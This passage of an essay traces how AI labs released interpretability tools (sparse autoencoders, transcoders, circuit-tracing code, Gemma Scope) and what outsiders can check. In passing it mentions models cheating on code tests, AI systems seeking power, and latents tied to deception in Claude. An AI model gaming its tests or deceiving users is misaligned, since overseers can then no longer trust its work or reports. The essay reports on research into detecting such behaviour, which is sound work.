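Gao was one of eleven contributors named in *Transformer Debugger*, the team's announcement. The team also thanked Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia and did not work at OpenAI, for helping to design the part that predicts activations from explanations. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the release included autoencoders for GPT-2 and the texts that most strongly activate each component. The team released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, even commercially.

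When Gao's team published its work on GPT-4 in June 2024, OpenAI released a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and the code for using them. For the GPT-4 autoencoder, it released only a public viewer of texts that activate a given latent. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but two reasons are likely. Outsiders have no GPT-4 activations to run through the autoencoder, so its weights would be little use to them. The weights would also reveal the width of those activations, which OpenAI keeps secret.

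The November 2025 release was more complete. Gao and colleagues published the weights of every sparse model in their experiments, the circuits they had extracted, and code for drawing them. The team used one of these models, with 0.4 billion parameters, to study bracket counting and variable types. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a ready-to-run version of that model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* has let people browse one of the sparse models online since February 2026. OpenAI gave up very little commercially by releasing the models, because they are small, inefficient and trained only to write Python.

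Anthropic has tended to share displays of its results. Bricken and colleagues put a feature browser online in October 2023. Templeton and colleagues also included one in their Claude 3 Sonnet paper. They wrote that Claude was proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They did not report the model's size, left the units off some graphs and showed a simplified version of how the model splits text into tokens.

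In May 2025 Anthropic released a program that draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of some of the steps a model took to reach a particular output (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In such a graph, the latents for "Texas" and "capital" might both point to one for "Austin". Users can change a latent and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the program in a fellowship at Anthropic, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the same four people as authors. Cunningham had co-written the papers that introduced the method, but Anthropic does not name him as a developer of the tools.

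The examples in Anthropic's announcement were two small open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The graphs for Gemma also depend on transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, using a few latents at a time. Outsiders needed another company's model and transcoders to use Anthropic's method.

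### Google DeepMind's larger release

Most outsiders could not have afforded the project that produced those dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders with a total of over 30 million latents, or more than 2,000 autoencoders counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

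The team also needed an enormous amount of storage, because it saved the activations to disk before training on them. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so 8 billion tokens stored as 32-bit numbers take up

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

for a single layer. That is nearly ten times as much as the weights in all the checkpoints that had filled EleutherAI's disks. The whole project saved about 20 petabytes. Lieberum and colleagues still considered this a good bargain, since they calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as generating them once more.

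Gemma Scope had ten authors, all at Google DeepMind, and none is a documented EleutherAI alumnus. They wanted to help researchers outside industry who could not afford to train dictionaries themselves. Most earlier work on modern models had covered only one layer, and they noted that much of it used proprietary models, which made it hard for others to build on. They cited two examples, the paper by Gao's team on GPT-4 and the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, and both projects included an EleutherAI alumnus.

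Alumni influenced Gemma Scope through their publications. Lieberum and colleagues initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and cited Gao's team and Anthropic's researchers for the technique. They also cited Cunningham's paper from the Discord project as evidence that autoencoders find directions that a model uses.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended the project to all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The new dictionaries have over a trillion parameters in total, and the company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then given sparse autoencoders a lower priority but hoped other researchers would find the tools useful. Some have since built on them, as in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

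In the table, "small" means any model well below the lab's strongest, and "none known" means no author or named developer is a documented alumnus.

| Release | Paper | Code | Weights for small models | Weights for frontier models | EleutherAI alumnus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one-layer model, October 2023 | Yes | No | No; feature browser | No | None known |
| OpenAI, Transformer Debugger, March 2024 | No | Yes | Autoencoders for GPT-2 | No | Gao |
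| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Yes | No | No | No; feature browser | Cunningham |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 autoencoder, June 2024 | Yes | Yes | Autoencoders for GPT-2 small | No; viewer | Gao |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Yes | Tutorial | Autoencoders for Gemma 2 | No | None known |
| Anthropic, circuit-tracing tools, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No; uses other companies' models | No | Cunningham, on the earlier method papers only |
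| OpenAI, sparse models, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | All sparse models in the paper | No | Gao |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Yes | Tutorial | Autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 | No | None known |

If alumni had made their labs more open, the labs should have released more from projects with an alumnus than from projects without one. Anthropic shows no sign of this. For Cunningham's best-known project, the team released a paper and a browser, as it had done before he appeared among its authors. No comparison is possible at OpenAI because Gao worked on all three releases. He may have argued for them, but OpenAI was already giving away small models before he arrived. Google DeepMind released the most without any known alumni.

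The labs' choices mostly depended on which model a project studied. A lab could release weights when the model was already public or too weak to matter commercially, but when the model was a product, it published a paper and sometimes a viewer instead. Eight releases are too few to rule out a modest influence from the alumni's preference for open release.

### What the companies wanted

OpenAI had planned to become less open long before EleutherAI existed. Fortune (2024) reported on emails that OpenAI published in its dispute with Elon Musk, an early backer who was suing it. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who later co-led the Superalignment team, wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". According to the emails, Musk accepted this.

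Open release can also serve a company's interests. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do it soon, before the start-up Stability AI or somebody else did. He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email came out in *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, published an extract.

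Altman's plan to keep competitors out by releasing a model would have put pressure on Stability AI, one of EleutherAI's main supporters, which was helping to revive the group at the time. EleutherAI had released models for a different reason, so that outsiders wouldn't depend on companies like OpenAI. Gao had joined OpenAI by then, but nothing connects him with the plan.

OpenAI did not release such a model in 2022. It released its next open language models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 and kept its strongest models closed. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models has about 21 billion parameters and can run on a computer with 16 GB of memory, which roughly fits Altman's description. By then Meta and several Chinese companies had been giving away strong models for years, so OpenAI could no longer be the first to release one. The 2022 email shows that OpenAI's leaders had commercial reasons to consider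 open weights before gpt-oss, though it doesn't prove why the company released those models.

OpenAI also left most of its safety work unpublished, according to a former employee who wrote in 2025 that the company should do more to release it. Most of the safety work he saw was on practical risks, including hate speech, political bias, self-harm and biological weapons. Fewer people worked on the possibility that an AI system might seek power.

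An OpenAI employee, almost certainly Gao (another commenter called him Leo), disputed part of this on a forum. He said that OpenAI published most of its research on catastrophic risks, though there wasn't much of it, and that the unpublished work was usually more practical. He also said he had never met resistance to publishing such work. A commenter who had also worked at OpenAI replied that he had met resistance on several projects. Gao then agreed that he had probably been lucky and said he had heard from people he trusted that others had been prevented from publishing.

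Gao explained that OpenAI rewards people more for improving products than for writing papers, and prefers safety research that also makes its models more useful. He expected fewer promotions and less respect because he worked on the problems he considered important in the long run. This is the best evidence that his own character affected what OpenAI published, since most people would find it hard to keep ignoring such incentives. But he described his willingness to ignore them as a personal trait and didn't connect it with EleutherAI.

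Other commenters suggested more ordinary reasons for secrecy. Writing a paper takes a lot of time, and a company may not want critics or lawyers to examine its findings. Some safety research is also valuable to competitors. For instance, a lab that learned how to stop a model from cheating on the tests that check its code would have a better product and a good reason to keep the method secret.

### What came back to EleutherAI

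EleutherAI noted that Gao kept discussing alignment on the server, and it has since made his later research easier to use. It maintains Sparsify, an open-source library that trains TopK autoencoders on models from Hugging Face and roughly follows the method of his 2024 paper. Unlike Google DeepMind's team, Sparsify's developers chose to calculate activations during training instead of storing them. A small group can therefore use the library without petabytes of disk space, but must regenerate the activations whenever it tries new settings.

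EleutherAI also built Delphi, a library that writes and tests explanations of latents. It builds on the approach that OpenAI applied to GPT-2's neurons in 2023, adding scoring methods that take less computing power. In one scoring method, a language model reads an explanation and several short texts, then judges which texts should activate the latent, rather than predicting an activation for every token.

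Ideas have also gone from EleutherAI to the labs since the alumni left. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind adopted skip transcoders and cited a January 2025 paper from Belrose's team. If *x* is the input to a feed-forward layer and *z* the list of latent activations, an ordinary transcoder predicts the layer's output as

ŷ = Dz + b,

where the columns of *D* are the latents' directions and *b* is a learned offset. A skip transcoder adds one term:

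ŷ = Dz + b + Sx.

The learned matrix *S* handles any part of the layer's work that is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the latents can be used for the rest. Suppose a layer doubles one input and also detects French text. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents for both, but a skip transcoder can use *S* for the doubling. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the extra term was "strictly beneficial" and recommends the version that includes it.

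Some of the exchange has been direct collaboration. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a joint review of research on circuits. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, announced it along with open transcoders that span several layers and the code for training them. The project built on tools Anthropic had released that May. EleutherAI's researchers could therefore work with people at closed labs on published methods and open models, without access to anything the labs kept private.

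### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can reproduce the methods fairly well. They can train a TopK autoencoder on an open model or inspect OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. They can download the sparse model that counts brackets, give it a long nested list and see whether it makes the mistake that Gao's team predicted. They can also study dictionaries that they could never have afforded to train, covering every layer of Gemma 3.

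Outsiders can't check how much performance GPT-4 loses when it runs on reconstructed activations, because they would need GPT-4, its autoencoder and a series of smaller models of the same design, and OpenAI has released none of them. The viewer shows texts that OpenAI selected, but visitors can't run new text through the autoencoder or change a latent to see what happens.

Anthropic's browser has the same limitation. The critic of the Golden Gate Bridge latent had only a graph to work from, but with the weights could have counted the activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests the simple improvement of printing, beside each group of examples, its share of all activations. People outside Anthropic also cannot repeat the experiments in which a latent for honesty or secrecy changed what Claude told a user.

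Researchers can look for similar latents in an open model such as Gemma, and finding them would make Anthropic's account more believable. But the result may not hold for a much stronger model with different training. The labs are still asking outsiders to trust their claims about deception in their own products.
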